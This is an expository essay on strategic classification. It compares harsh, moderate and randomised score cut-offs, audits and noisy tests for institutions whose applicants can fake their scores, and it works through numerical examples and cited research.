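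If everyone can fake equally well, the cut-off should account for faking even when false negatives are much worse than false positives. When a false negative counts three times as much as a false positive, the ordinary cut-off in the example is 45 and the harsh one is 65. If everyone who responds fakes, the weighted total of errors is 250 with the ordinary cut-off and 75 with the harsh one.

The result reverses if good applicants can't raise their scores while bad ones still can. At a cut-off of 65, the agency would then reject 150 good applicants and accept about 56 bad ones, for a weighted total of 506. At 45, it would reject about 6 good applicants and accept 250 bad ones, for a total of 269. The case for leniency in disaster aid therefore depends on whether people in need can raise their scores as easily as people who aren't, and on how much worse it is to reject someone in need than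 to accept someone who isn't.

### When places are scarce

The main objection to leniency is that accepting bad applicants can also hurt good ones. An aid agency with a fixed budget has less to give each person in need if it also pays people who don't need aid. Milli and colleagues agree, and for this reason they reject the ordinary cut-off for disaster aid.

The most lenient policy is to accept everyone. In *Universal Basic Incomes vs. Targeted Transfers*, Hanna and Olken use data from Indonesia and Peru to compare universal payments with payments aimed at poor households. For the same total budget, the targeted programmes gave much larger amounts to the poor. Hanna and Olken conclude that targeting may do substantially more for welfare, even though it misclassifies some households and can treat equally poor ones differently.

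In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) studied a less extreme choice by simulating aid programmes in 17 African countries. In each, an agency with a fixed budget used satellite images and household surveys to find the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods. If the agency refused to miss any eligible neighbourhood, it had to spend more on surveys or on aid to ineligible places. As it became willing to miss more eligible neighbourhoods, up to 30%, the amount for each eligible recipient rose, partly because the money was divided among fewer recipients. The simulations did not include faking, which would have made generous rules even more expensive.

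When places are scarce, a harsh cut-off can even be better for good applicants as a group. Suppose the institution in the example has only 500 places and draws lots if more people pass. With a cut-off of 50, about 650 people would pass, each with a 77% chance of a place. The lottery makes passing worth less, so applicants would add at most 15 points to their scores instead of 20. Good applicants would get about 383 places and spend the equivalent of 4 places on faking, for a net gain of 379. With a cut-off of 70, exactly 500 people would pass, so there would be no lottery. Good applicants would get 475 places and spend the equivalent of 79 on faking, for a net gain of 396.

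This reply is weaker when accepting one applicant doesn't mean rejecting another. A lender with enough money for every loan worth making still loses money when a borrower defaults, but lending to that borrower didn't force it to refuse a good one.

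## The case for a moderate cut-off

When everyone in the example fakes, a cut-off of 60 leads to twice as many errors as 70. An institution should therefore choose 70 if it cares only about accuracy, knows that everyone will fake, and can keep to the cut-off it announces. The arguments for a lower cut-off apply when the institution also cares what good applicants spend, does not know how many people will fake, or cannot resist changing the cut-off afterwards.

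### Weighing effort against errors

Milli and colleagues rule out anything above the harsh cut-off, because it would add to the burden without improving accuracy. They leave each institution to choose between the ordinary cut-off and the harsh one, or a point in between, since the value of accuracy varies between settings.

In the example, the choice comes down to one number. Let w be the number of errors that count as much as one prize (the value of acceptance) spent by good applicants. If everyone fakes, the total costs, measured in errors, are:

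- 200 + 4.2w at a cut-off of 50
- 100 + 33.3w at a cut-off of 60
- 50 + 79.2w at a cut-off of 70

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 adds 50 errors and saves good applicants 45.8 prizes, so it is worthwhile if w is above 50/45.8, or about 1.09. Lowering it from 60 to 50 adds another 100 errors and saves only 29.2 prizes, so it is worthwhile if w is above 100/29.2, or about 3.43. If w is between those two values, 60 is the best of the three cut-offs.

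| w | Total cost at 50 | Total cost at 60 | Total cost at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 202 | 117 | 90 |
| 2 | 208 | 167 | 208 |
| 5 | 221 | 267 | 446 |

These totals include only what good applicants actually spend, because the 25 who give up at a cut-off of 70 already count as errors. Using the social burden instead would count their loss twice, and a cut-off of 60 would then overtake 70 at a w of about 0.67.

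It is hard to say what w should be, but 1 is a possible starting point, because a good applicant who is rejected loses exactly one prize. That value suits an institution that considers both kinds of error equally bad and minds rejecting good applicants only because of what those applicants lose. With w at 1, the harsh cut-off is slightly better, with a total of 129 against 133. But a lender that gains from accuracy and does not pay for the applicants' effort has no commercial reason to set w above zero.

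If the institution can choose any cut-off and gives any weight to effort, the harsh cut-off of 70 is never the best choice, because the first steps down from it add very few errors. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 69 lets in ten more people, who start between 49 and 50 and are almost as likely to be good as bad. This adds only half an error and saves good applicants effort worth about 3.9 prizes. Lowering it from 60 to 59 lets in ten more people, all of them bad, and saves about 4.8 prizes. The best cut-off is about 65 when w is 1 and 60 when w is 2, and it does not reach 50 until w is 8.

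### Hedging against an unknown share of fakers

The second argument sets burden aside and supposes that only some applicants fake. Let s be the share who do, and suppose that faking is unrelated to an applicant's score or quality. The total number of errors is then a mixture of the results with and without faking:

- at 50: 50(1 − s) + 200s = 50 + 150s
- at 60: 100(1 − s) + 100s = 100
- at 70: 200(1 − s) + 50s = 200 − 150s

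Of these three cut-offs, 50 is best if fewer than a third of applicants fake, 60 is best if between a third and two thirds do, and 70 is best if more do.

To find the exact best cut-off, consider raising a cut-off c by one point. If c is between 50 and 60, the institution now rejects honest applicants who score c. Among ten such people, the good outnumber the bad by c − 50. It also shuts out fakers who start at c − 20. They start below 40, so all of them are bad, and shutting out ten of them removes ten errors. The two effects balance when (1 − s)(c − 50) = 10s, which gives

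c = 40 + 10/(1 − s), for s up to 1/2.

Above 60, the honest applicants at the cut-off are all good, so each extra point adds 10(1 − s) errors. The fakers whom it shuts out now start between 40 and 50, where the bad outnumber the good by 70 − c in every ten. The balance is 10(1 − s) = s(70 − c), which gives

c = 60 + 10(2s − 1)/s, for s from 1/2 upwards.

| Share who fake | Best cut-off | Errors at the best cut-off | Errors at 50 | Errors at 60 | Errors at 70 |
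|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 10% | 51.1 | 64 | 65 | 100 | 185 |
| One third | 55 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Half | 60 | 100 | 125 | 100 | 125 |
| Two thirds | 65 | 92 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 68.9 | 64 | 185 | 100 | 65 |
| All | 70 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 50 |

An institution that doesn't know s can put its average estimate into the formula, because the number of errors at any given cut-off changes linearly with s. If it thinks it equally likely that everyone will fake or that nobody will, it should use one half and choose 60. Planning for the worst case, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend when costs are unknown, also leads to 60. That cut-off produces 100 errors however many people fake. Any higher cut-off produces more errors if nobody fakes, and any lower one produces more if everybody does.

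A cut-off of 60 produces 100 errors in both extreme cases, rejecting 100 good applicants if nobody fakes and accepting 100 bad ones if everybody does. For an aid agency that counts each good applicant rejected as three errors, the weighted total is 300 in the first case and 100 in the second, so 60 is no longer a neutral choice. A cut-off of 60 also rejects an honest applicant who scores 55, however rare faking turns out to be.

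*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* supports the general direction of this argument. In a simulation of 100,000 people, half of them good, the best cut-off fell as the share who never responded rose. It also fell when people responded but misjudged where the cut-off was, so that some overshot it and others fell short. The paper also proves, under mild technical assumptions, that assuming perfect responses gives the most extreme cut-off for any population in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody who would pass a higher cut-off would fail a lower one. Doubts about whether people will respond perfectly are therefore a reason to go below the harsh cut-off, not above it.

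### Does the compromise depend on convenient numbers?

A critic could rightly object that 60 wins only because of the weights or shares chosen for the example. Among all possible cut-offs, 60 is the best only if w is 2 in the first argument or s is one half in the second. An institution that knows that 95% of applicants fake should choose 69.5, which is not a moderate cut-off.

The case for some cut-off between 50 and 70 is much less sensitive to the assumptions. It holds for every w between 0 and 8 when everyone fakes, and for every s between none and all when effort doesn't count. The two arguments also reinforce each other. Hedging alone gives a cut-off of 65 if two thirds of applicants fake, and weighing effort alone gives about 65 if everyone fakes and w is 1. If two thirds fake and w is 1, the best cut-off is exactly 60. An institution that thinks both considerations matter a little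 may therefore end up further below 70 than either alone would justify.

### Cut-offs that the institution would keep

The third argument doesn't depend on w or s, because it assumes that everyone responds and is about which cut-offs an institution would then want to keep. Milli and colleagues prove that these cut-offs form an interval whose upper end is the harsh cut-off. Their proof assumes that the two errors are equally bad, that the cost of faking changes smoothly, and that applicants' chances of being good cover every value from 0 to 1.

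Each cut-off in the interval is part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone. Applicants are already doing the best they can against the cut-off, so the only remaining question is whether the institution would want to move it. The institution must still want to accept everyone above the cut-off, reject everyone left below it, and accept the people bunched exactly at it. Wanting to accept that last group requires at least half of them to be good.

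A cut-off of 50 fails this last test, because only one in eight of the people bunched there is good. The institution could reduce its errors from 200 to 50 by rejecting them all. Applicants who foresaw this would aim slightly higher, and the institution would be tempted to raise the cut-off again. At 55, about 28% of the bunch are good, so rejecting them would still reduce errors. The share reaches exactly half at 60 and seven eighths at 70. Cut-offs above 70 fail because the institution would want to lower them. At 75, people who start between 50 and 55 can't reach the cut-off, so they stay where they are. Most of them are good, and a lower cut-off would let them in.

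The interval in the example therefore runs from 60 to 70. Milli and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because an institution that wants a stable cut-off does not have to choose the one with the greatest burden. At 60, the social burden is less than a third of what it is at 70, but the institution makes 50 more errors than at 70. It gains nothing by rejecting the bunch at 60, but it would if the bunch contained even slightly more bad applicants than expected. A cut-off of 62, where about 60% of the bunch are good, would leave some margin.

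### Should an institution aim for an equilibrium?

Research on spam gives another reason to prefer a Nash equilibrium. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) points out that the Stackelberg approach suits an opponent who knows the filter completely. The paper considers this assumption usually too pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies don't publish full details of their defences. It therefore models the two sides as choosing at the same time, each knowing the other's aims but not its move.

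They tested the idea on four collections of email, training each filter on 400 old messages and using it on later ones. A filter based on the Nash equilibrium did significantly better than the corresponding ordinary filter in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in five. A more artificial test used a formula to produce the spammers' response. Each filter received a score from 0 to 1 that combined how much spam it caught with how much of what it blocked was spam. On one provider's email, the ordinary filter scored 0.957 when spammers did nothing and 0.912 when they adapted. The Nash filter scored about 0.925 both times. Like a cut-off of 60 in the example, it did somewhat worse when people didn't respond but better when they did.

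However, the argument is hard to apply to a published cut-off. Brückner and colleagues say it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium only if both sides move at once and there is only one equilibrium. Here, applicants can read the cut-off before they respond, and the example has an interval of equilibria. If applicants prepared for a cut-off of 60 but the institution used 70, it would accept only the 300 people who started above 70 and reject 200 good applicants. Publishing the cut-off prevents this mismatch, but it also makes the institution the leader, and a leader that cared only about accuracy and could keep its word would choose 70.

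Two of the same researchers had already argued for leading. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn against relying on a Nash equilibrium when there may be several, when the opponent may not follow it or when the opponent can test the filter before acting. On the same four collections of email, their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a Nash filter in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, a nearly even result. Their other two Stackelberg filters lost to the Nash filter more often than they beat it. These filters weigh many features of a message, so the results offer little guidance on where to set a single cut-off.

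Stability also depends on everyone responding. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* proves that if any randomly chosen share of applicants never responds, however small, no stable cut-off exists. Suppose half the applicants in the example fake. At any cut-off above 50, the honest applicants who score between 50 and the cut-off are mostly good, so the institution would want to lower the cut-off to 50 to accept them. At a cut-off of 50, most of the fakers scoring exactly 50 are bad, so it would want to raise the cut-off just enough to reject them. If it reset the cut-off after every round to suit the latest scores, the cut-off would rise gradually from 50 to about 58, drop back to 50 and start rising again.

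This puts two of the arguments for moderation in conflict. Hedging makes sense only if some applicants might not fake, but the interval of stable cut-offs exists only if all of them do. The paper offers a partial solution. If applicants aim at slightly different points around the cut-off instead of bunching exactly on it, there is at least one cut-off from which small adjustments bring no immediate gain, even if some applicants never respond.

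### Raising the bar gradually

Applicants rarely understand a new rule perfectly on its first day. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. An institution can't easily predict how fast such knowledge will spread. Milli and colleagues suggest that the institution could assume applicants will eventually respond perfectly, but raise the cut-off gradually from the ordinary level to the harsh one.

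The hedging formula applies this suggestion by starting the cut-off at 50 and raising it to 55 when a third of applicants fake, 60 when half do and 65 when two thirds do. Going straight to 70 when only a tenth of applicants fake would cause 185 errors, compared with 64 at the best cut-off for that share. Staying at 50 until 90% fake would cause just as many errors.

To follow the schedule, the institution has to estimate the share of applicants who fake. In the example, it can count the applicants who score exactly at the cut-off. Each of these cut-offs has 200 applicants close enough below it to reach it by faking, so a count of 60 would mean that 30% are faking. Real applicants overshoot or fall short, which makes the count less reliable. The institution also has to plan for how applicants will respond to the next cut-off. If it fits each new cut-off only to the last round of scores, it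 risks the swings between 50 and 58.

Raising the cut-off gradually treats people differently according to when they apply. Someone whose score starts at 55 passes without effort in the early rounds but later has to fake to get in. If everyone eventually learns to fake, the cut-off still ends at 70 and imposes the full burden of a harsh cut-off. An institution has a reason to stop below 70 only if some applicants never fake or if it gives weight to the burden on good applicants.

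## The case against a single sharp cut-off

Moving a cut-off does not change the reward for reaching it. Wherever it is set, the point that brings an applicant up to the cut-off earns the whole reward, and every other point earns nothing. With a cut-off of 50, an applicant who starts at 49 can gain acceptance by giving up a twentieth of its value. Critics of a sharp cut-off would rather make each extra point worth less, or check whether the points are genuine, than keep looking for the best cut-off.

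### Leaning less on the score

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decisions that come in degrees, such as the size of a scholarship or a website's place in search results. In their model, each applicant has a natural score, which is what they would score with no reason to fake, and a gaming ability, which varies from person to person. The institution wants the award to match the natural score. It sets the award at a constant plus β times the observed score, so β measures how heavily it leans on the data. Applicants respond in proportion to β:

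observed score = natural score + m × β × gaming ability,

where m reflects how easy the score is to fake in general. If everyone had the same gaming ability, all scores would rise equally and the institution could simply subtract the difference. But abilities differ, so a higher β makes the observed score a worse guide to the natural one.

An institution might keep re-estimating β from the latest data until β is the best response to the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik prove that the institution would do better to commit to a β below this fixed point. Its total loss is the information that faking destroys plus the misallocation from not making the best use of the information that remains. At the fixed point, misallocation is zero, which is its minimum, so a small cut in β hardly increases it. The same cut reduces the information lost by more, so the total loss falls.

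Frankel and Kartik give an example in which m is 1 and natural scores and gaming abilities are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. The total loss, measured as average squared error, is then (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| β | Information lost | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best if nobody faked) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
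| 0 (ignores the score) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from taking faking into account at all, and commitment reduces the remaining loss by about 9%. The best β is never very far below the fixed point, and it is always at least 79% of the fixed point when natural scores and gaming abilities are unrelated.

The conclusion reverses if the institution values gaming ability enough. A college may do so because it believes that students who are good at preparing for a test will also do well in their courses. In the example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college is looking for, the college should give the score more weight than at the fixed point.

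### A lottery around the line

A lender can accept a random 59% of the borrowers with a given score instead of accepting all or none of them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* considers rules that give each score a published chance of acceptance. If that chance never rises faster than the cost of faking as the score increases, nobody gains by faking.

In the running example, faking each point costs a twentieth of the value of a prize, so the chance of acceptance can rise by up to five percentage points per point of score without making faking worthwhile. Suppose the institution rejects everyone below 40, accepts everyone above 60 and draws lots in between, with a chance of 25% at a score of 45, 50% at 50 and 75% at 55. An applicant at 50 could raise their chance from 50% to 100% by faking 10 points, but this would cost half a prize, which is exactly what they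 would gain. We assume that applicants who would only break even don't fake. If the chance rose slightly more slowly with score, they would lose by faking.

| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Prizes that good applicants spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 50 | 200 | 0 | 4 |
| Cut-off of 60 | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Cut-off of 70 | 25 | 25 | 79 |
| Lottery from 40 to 60 | 33 | 33 | 0 |

The lottery makes about 67 errors, more than the harsh cut-off. But it does better than every fixed cut-off if spending by good applicants equal to the value of one prize counts as at least about 0.21 errors.

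Under the cut-off of 60, an applicant who starts at 50 puts in effort worth half a prize to win a whole one, for a net gain of half a prize. The lottery gives the same applicant a 50% chance of a prize for no effort, which is worth the same on average. The two are equal in this way at every starting score, so no applicant is worse off on average. Under the lottery, 33 good applicants are rejected, but good applicants as a group avoid effort worth 33 prizes. The institution gains because acceptances of bad applicants fall from 100 to 33.

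The paper's general proof works in the same way. It takes any rule and replaces it with one that gives each applicant a chance of acceptance equal to what they would have gained under the original rule, minus their effort. If a good applicant spending effort worth the full prize counts as at least as bad as one error, then nobody fakes under at least one of the best rules. The proof assumes that lowering a score takes no effort and that faking in several steps never takes less effort than faking all at once.

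The lottery also helps an institution that doesn't know what share of applicants are willing to fake. It produces 67 errors whatever that share is, because it gives those applicants no reason to fake. Even a fixed cut-off chosen for the true share produces fewer errors only if that share is below about 12% or above about 88%.

However, the institution still has to know how hard faking is for applicants. If the true reach is 22 points, the burden of faking each point is slightly less than the value of the added chance of acceptance. Everyone who starts between 38 and 60 would then fake up to 60, and the institution would accept 120 bad applicants. Spreading the lottery over scores from 35 to 65 would deter faking by anyone with a reach of up to 30 points, but increase the number of errors to 86.

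### When a lottery is also more accurate

A lottery can beat every fixed cut-off on accuracy alone if the institution can't raise the cut-off far enough. Suppose the test in the example had a top mark of 60, and everyone who now scores above 60 received 60 instead. A cut-off of 70 would be impossible, and the best available cut-off, 60, would produce 100 errors, compared with 67 for the lottery. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* illustrates the problem with someone who judges intelligence by the number of books in a person's study. As books get cheaper, the number required has to rise, until it exceeds what a study can hold.

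The paper's smallest example has two marks. Half the applicants are good and have the higher mark, and the other half are bad and have the lower mark. Moving up takes away half the benefit of being accepted. Any fixed rule is right about only 50% of applicants, because everyone with the lower mark moves up if the higher one guarantees acceptance. Accepting everyone with the higher mark and a random half of those with the lower one removes the reason to move, and is right about 75% of applicants.

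The best lottery sometimes favours a lower score over a higher one. Suppose a third of applicants have each of three marks, and only those with the lowest mark are bad. They can get the middle mark without effort, but anyone who doesn't already have the top mark needs effort worth 0.9 of the value of being accepted to reach it. The institution accepts everyone with the top mark, nobody with the middle one and 10% of those with the lowest. Applicants with the middle mark then make the effort to move up, while those with the lowest keep their mark and take the 10% chance. This rule is right about 97% of the time, whereas no fixed rule can exceed 67%. However, it would be hard to explain to an applicant with the middle mark.

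### Near-equals and exact equals

A sharp cut-off also treats similar people very differently. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant who starts at 51 puts in effort worth 95% of the prize and gets in, while one who starts at 49 makes no effort and stays out. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed cut-offs in general have this problem. Whatever limit one sets on how differently the institution may treat two people, relative to how different they are, some pair will exceed it, both in the decision and in the effort. They propose drawing the cut-off at random from a wide enough range.

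They tested this on 5,000 simulated borrowers based on American credit scores. The largest ratio of the difference in two borrowers' chances of acceptance to the difference between the borrowers themselves fell from 4.4 to 0.1. The F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. The F1 score fell much more on the records of 18,692 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. Even the mildest version of the remedy reduced it from 0.68 to 0.59.

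In this model, applicants learn the randomly drawn cut-off before they respond, so the randomness spreads out their effort but still leaves them a reason to fake. Suppose the institution in the example draws a cut-off between 60 and 80, with every value equally likely, and announces it. It makes 67 errors on average, as many as the lottery, but good applicants spend effort worth 75 prizes on average. If it instead draws a cut-off between 40 and 60 after applicants have submitted their scores, it makes the same average number of errors and nobody has a reason to fake.

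One objection to a lottery is that it may admit one applicant with a score of 50 and reject another with the same score, even though both had the same chance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* acknowledges that the law may forbid this. Drawing one cut-off for a whole round of applications partly addresses the objection, because everyone in that round with the same score gets the same decision. But applicants with the same score in different rounds may still get different decisions, and the number of errors in the example would vary between 50 and 100 depending on the draw.

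### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

A human reviewer can investigate borderline applicants instead of leaving the decision to chance. Alkarmi and colleagues calculate how much this saves in their model, where scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Let r be the reach and c the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. With a cut-off of zero and no reviews, the average loss per applicant is r/4, as long as r is no more than 2. If c is no more than 1/2, the best review band extends r either side of zero. This reduces the loss to cr/4, because bad applicants who start within r of zero go to review instead of faking their way in. With r = 1 and c = 0.3, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075. If c is more than 1/2, the best band extends r/2 either side of zero, and the loss falls only to r/8.

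Cheap reviews stop all faking by bad applicants if r is no more than 2. Expensive ones reduce the total points they fake by a quarter. But when faking is easy, a band can increase that total, because the bad applicants who still get across have to fake more points to do so. This happens even with cheap reviews if r is between about 2.8 and 4.

These comparisons overstate the band's advantage because they leave the original cut-off at zero. If r is no more than 2, an institution that raised the cut-off from zero to r would make no errors and need no reviews, since the honest score in this model shows exactly who is good. The case for review therefore depends on reviewers learning something that the score doesn't show.

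Suppose that reviewers in the running example always find out the truth. The institution could accept everyone who scores 80 or more, reject everyone below 40 and review everyone in the band between. Bad applicants wouldn't find it worthwhile to fake a score of 80, and they would gain nothing by faking a score in the band. Good applicants in the band wouldn't need to fake. The institution would make no errors but would have to carry out 400 reviews. A single cut-off of 70 leads to 50 errors, so if only errors and review costs matter, the band is better only when a review costs less than an eighth as much as an error. If good applicants' effort also matters, and effort worth one prize counts as much as one error, a review can cost up to about a third as much as an error.

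### Audits and fines

Instead of reviewing every doubtful case, an institution can audit a sample of applicants or test only those who declare themselves good. In the model of Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, applicants report some facts about themselves, and any liar whom an audit catches loses the prize and pays a fine. If the fine is f prizes and the chance of an audit is a, a lie that wins acceptance gains

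1 − (1 + f) × a.

Lying therefore has no expected benefit once the chance of an audit, a, reaches 1/(1 + f), where f is the fine as a multiple of the prize. This threshold is 50% if the fine equals one prize and 20% if it equals four.

Estornell and colleagues assume that lying itself costs nothing, but in the running example each faked point costs a twentieth of a prize. Audits that always detect faking therefore shorten the reach from 20 points to 20 × [1 − (1 + f) × a], or to zero if that is negative.

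| Chance of an audit | Reach with no fine | Reach with a fine of 1 prize | Reach with a fine of 4 prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| 25% | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) generalises this by adding the expected penalty to the cost of faking. In its example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 of the prize or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught loses the prize and pays a fine of the same size. A 5% chance of detection raises the expected cost of lying to 0.3, so the applicant lies. A 40% chance raises it to 1, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

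Estornell and colleagues also work out whom to audit when a cut-off decides who gets in. The best policy gives everyone who passed and could have gained by lying the same chance of an audit. If some lies were less likely to be audited, applicants would choose those. This result assumes that all lies take the same effort. In the running example, higher scores take more effort to fake, so the institution can audit high scorers less often. With a cut-off of 50 and a fine of one prize, it has to audit half the applicants who score 50, a quarter of those who score 60 and none who score 70 or more. That takes about 50 audits, and nobody has a reason to fake a score. The institution makes 50 errors, the same as with a cut-off of 70, but good applicants are spared the 79 prizes' worth of effort they spend under that cut-off.

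This result assumes that audits never mistake honest applicants for fakers. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti warn that once audits are frequent enough to deter faking, further audits can only harm honest applicants. Even the right number of audits can harm them, because if nobody fakes, everyone found to have faked is innocent. Suppose that one audit in ten wrongly finds faking. With no fine, the institution would need 100 audits, and ten honest applicants would lose one prize each. With a fine of one prize, it would need 50 audits, and five would lose two prizes each. With a fine of four prizes, it would need only 20 audits, but two would lose five prizes each. The total harm is ten prizes in every case, but a larger fine concentrates it on fewer people.

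A firm that pays for audits but doesn't bear the harm to innocent people therefore prefers large fines and few audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a planner who cares about that harm, and thinks it grows faster than the fine, would choose smaller fines and more audits. They also show that when everyone faces the same audit rate, the best policy can leave some fraud in place, because the people who lose least when caught are the hardest to deter.

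Audits are most useful when the institution can't raise the cut-off. In the example with two marks, free and perfectly accurate audits would make every decision correct, while the lottery is right only 75% of the time. When the institution can raise the cut-off, audits improve accuracy less, and their main advantage is sparing good applicants the effort of meeting a higher cut-off.

### Keeping to the rule

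These alternatives work only if applicants believe that the institution will stick to them, and the institution will often be tempted to abandon them. In Frankel and Kartik's example, once applicants have responded to a β of 0.59, the best β for the resulting data is 0.74. Similarly, once the lottery has led everyone to submit an honest score, the institution could drop the lottery, apply a cut-off of 50 and make 50 errors instead of 67. But if applicants expected this in the next round, they would fake their scores up to 50 and the institution would make 200 errors. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* proves that any lottery more accurate than every fixed cut-off creates this kind of temptation. An institution whose audits have stopped all faking may also see little reason to keep paying for them.

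A bank that deliberately under-uses credit data is at a disadvantage to banks that don't, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point, and see a possible role for government intervention. Lotteries also need coordination between lenders. If two lenders in the example each run the lottery from 40 to 60 independently, and a borrower needs only one loan, an applicant at 50 has a 75% chance of getting one instead of 50%. Just above 40, each extra point is then worth almost a tenth of a prize, about twice what it costs to fake, so faking is worthwhile again.

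One way to make the promise credible is to give the institution less precise information. A student can raise an expected exam mark by cramming, but can't control luck on the day. Suppose the test in the running example had a random error of up to 10 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A fixed cut-off of 50 would then give applicants the same chances as the lottery from 40 to 60. The institution would have no reason to move the cut-off afterwards, because someone with an observed score of 50 would be as likely to be good as bad. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* suggests that policymakers could achieve this by restricting what decision-makers see, which is easier than making them promise to ignore it. The paper also gives an example in which two groups are equally qualified but one can fake more easily than the other. With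 exact scores and one cut-off, the institution judges the smaller group less accurately, even if that group finds faking easier. Enough noise to stop both groups from faking makes the accuracy equal. But noise makes decisions less accurate when few people would have faked anyway. The noisy test in the running example makes 67 errors even if everyone is honest, while an exact one would make 50.

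## Does a higher cut-off discourage faking or provoke it?

A higher cut-off discourages some applicants from faking and provokes others to fake more. In the running example, raising it from 60 to 70 makes an applicant who would score 45 honestly give up faking, but makes one who would score 55 honestly fake 15 points instead of 5. The number of people who fake stays at 200, because someone new starts faking whenever someone else gives up.

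Accuracy depends on how many bad applicants fake. That number is zero at a cut-off of 0, rises to 200 at a cut-off of 20, stays there until 40, and then falls to zero at 80. More bad applicants therefore fake at a moderate cut-off than at a very low or very high one.

These applicants know exactly what score their effort will produce. When luck also affects the score, effort only improves the chance of passing. It helps most when the cut-off is neither very low nor very high, because applicants will probably pass a very low one anyway and fail a very high one however much they prepare.

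### A model with noisy scores

Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2023), in *Testing under information manipulation*, build a model around this pattern. A manager hires or rejects candidates, who are either good or bad ("fit" or "unfit" in the paper). Each candidate knows which they are, but the manager sees only a test score between 0 and 1. The score depends partly on luck and partly on the candidate's readiness for the test. Good candidates start out readier than bad ones. Anyone can become readier through effort, but all such effort counts as faking in the model.

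The two kinds of error are equally bad. Let κ be the number of bad candidates for each good one. The manager's expected loss at a cut-off of s is then proportional to

(chance that a good candidate fails at s) + κ × (chance that a bad candidate passes at s).

The manager announces the cut-off, candidates choose their effort, and then luck determines the scores. Each candidate wants to minimise the chance of failing plus the cost of effort, both measured in units of the prize. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun prove that each type of candidate's effort rises with the cut-off to a single peak and then falls. Their proof relies on higher scores being relatively more common among readier candidates, the same condition that justified using a single cut-off.

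They call a committed cut-off soft if it is below the after-the-fact best cut-off, and harsh if it is above it. A manager with a soft cut-off rejects nobody whose score suggests they are worth hiring, but hires some people whose scores suggest they are slightly more likely to be bad than good. The comparison is with the after-the-fact best cut-off rather than the ordinary one, so a soft cut-off can still be above the ordinary one. The cut-off of 70 in the running example is not harsh, because the institution would still choose it after everyone had responded.

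### When only bad candidates respond

Suppose that good candidates' readiness is fixed and only bad candidates make an effort. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun prove that the best cut-off to commit to is soft when candidates are probably good and harsh when they are probably bad. The base rate at which the best cut-off switches from soft to harsh depends on the test. If candidates are so likely to be good or bad that no score could change the decision, the manager accepts or rejects everyone.

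As with committing to under-use data, a small move away from the cut-off that is best after the fact does almost no direct harm, so it is worthwhile if it reduces faking. When most candidates are good, the manager wants a low cut-off, in the range where raising it provokes more faking, so lowering it slightly helps. When most are bad, the manager wants a high cut-off, in the range where raising it discourages faking, so raising it slightly helps.

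An example from the working-paper version, Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's *Testing under Information Manipulation*, shows the size of these moves. A bad candidate who makes no effort is equally likely to get any score, and so passes with probability 1 − s. Effort of e raises that probability by e × s(1 − s) and costs e²/2. The candidate therefore chooses

e = s(1 − s),

which is 0.1875 at a cut-off of 0.25, peaks at 0.25 when the cut-off is 0.5, and is back to 0.1875 at 0.75. With good candidates' readiness at its maximum of 1, they fail with probability s². The manager therefore minimises

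s² + κ × [1 − s + s²(1 − s)²],

and the best commitment satisfies

2s = κ × [1 − 2s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)].

We find the cut-off that is best after the fact by holding effort at the level the committed cut-off produced. If that level is 0.1875, the condition becomes 2s = κ × [1 − 0.1875(1 − 2s)].

| Bad candidates per good one (κ) | Share who are good | Ordinary cut-off | After-the-fact best | Best commitment |
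|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.615 | 62% | 0.308 | 0.283 | 0.25 (soft) |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.263 | 44% | 0.632 | 0.672 | 0.75 (harsh) |

In the first row, even the after-the-fact best cut-off is below the ordinary one. Faking moves bad candidates' scores from the lower half of the scale to the upper half, so a score of 0.3 becomes less suspicious and a score of 0.7 more suspicious. Commitment then lowers the cut-off further. Once there are two or more bad candidates for each good one, even a perfect score is not convincing enough, so the manager rejects everyone.

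The base rate therefore affects the level of the best cut-off and also determines whether the manager should raise or lower the cut-off to correct for faking. Two lenders could face the same kind of faking but need opposite corrections if most applicants repay at one and default at the other.

Candidates always prefer a lower cut-off, so everyone can benefit if the manager commits to one lower than they would otherwise use. In the first row, the cut-off would be about 0.280 without commitment, and committing to 0.25 helps the manager and both good and bad candidates. In the third row, it would be about 0.681 without commitment, and committing to 0.75 helps the manager but hurts the candidates.

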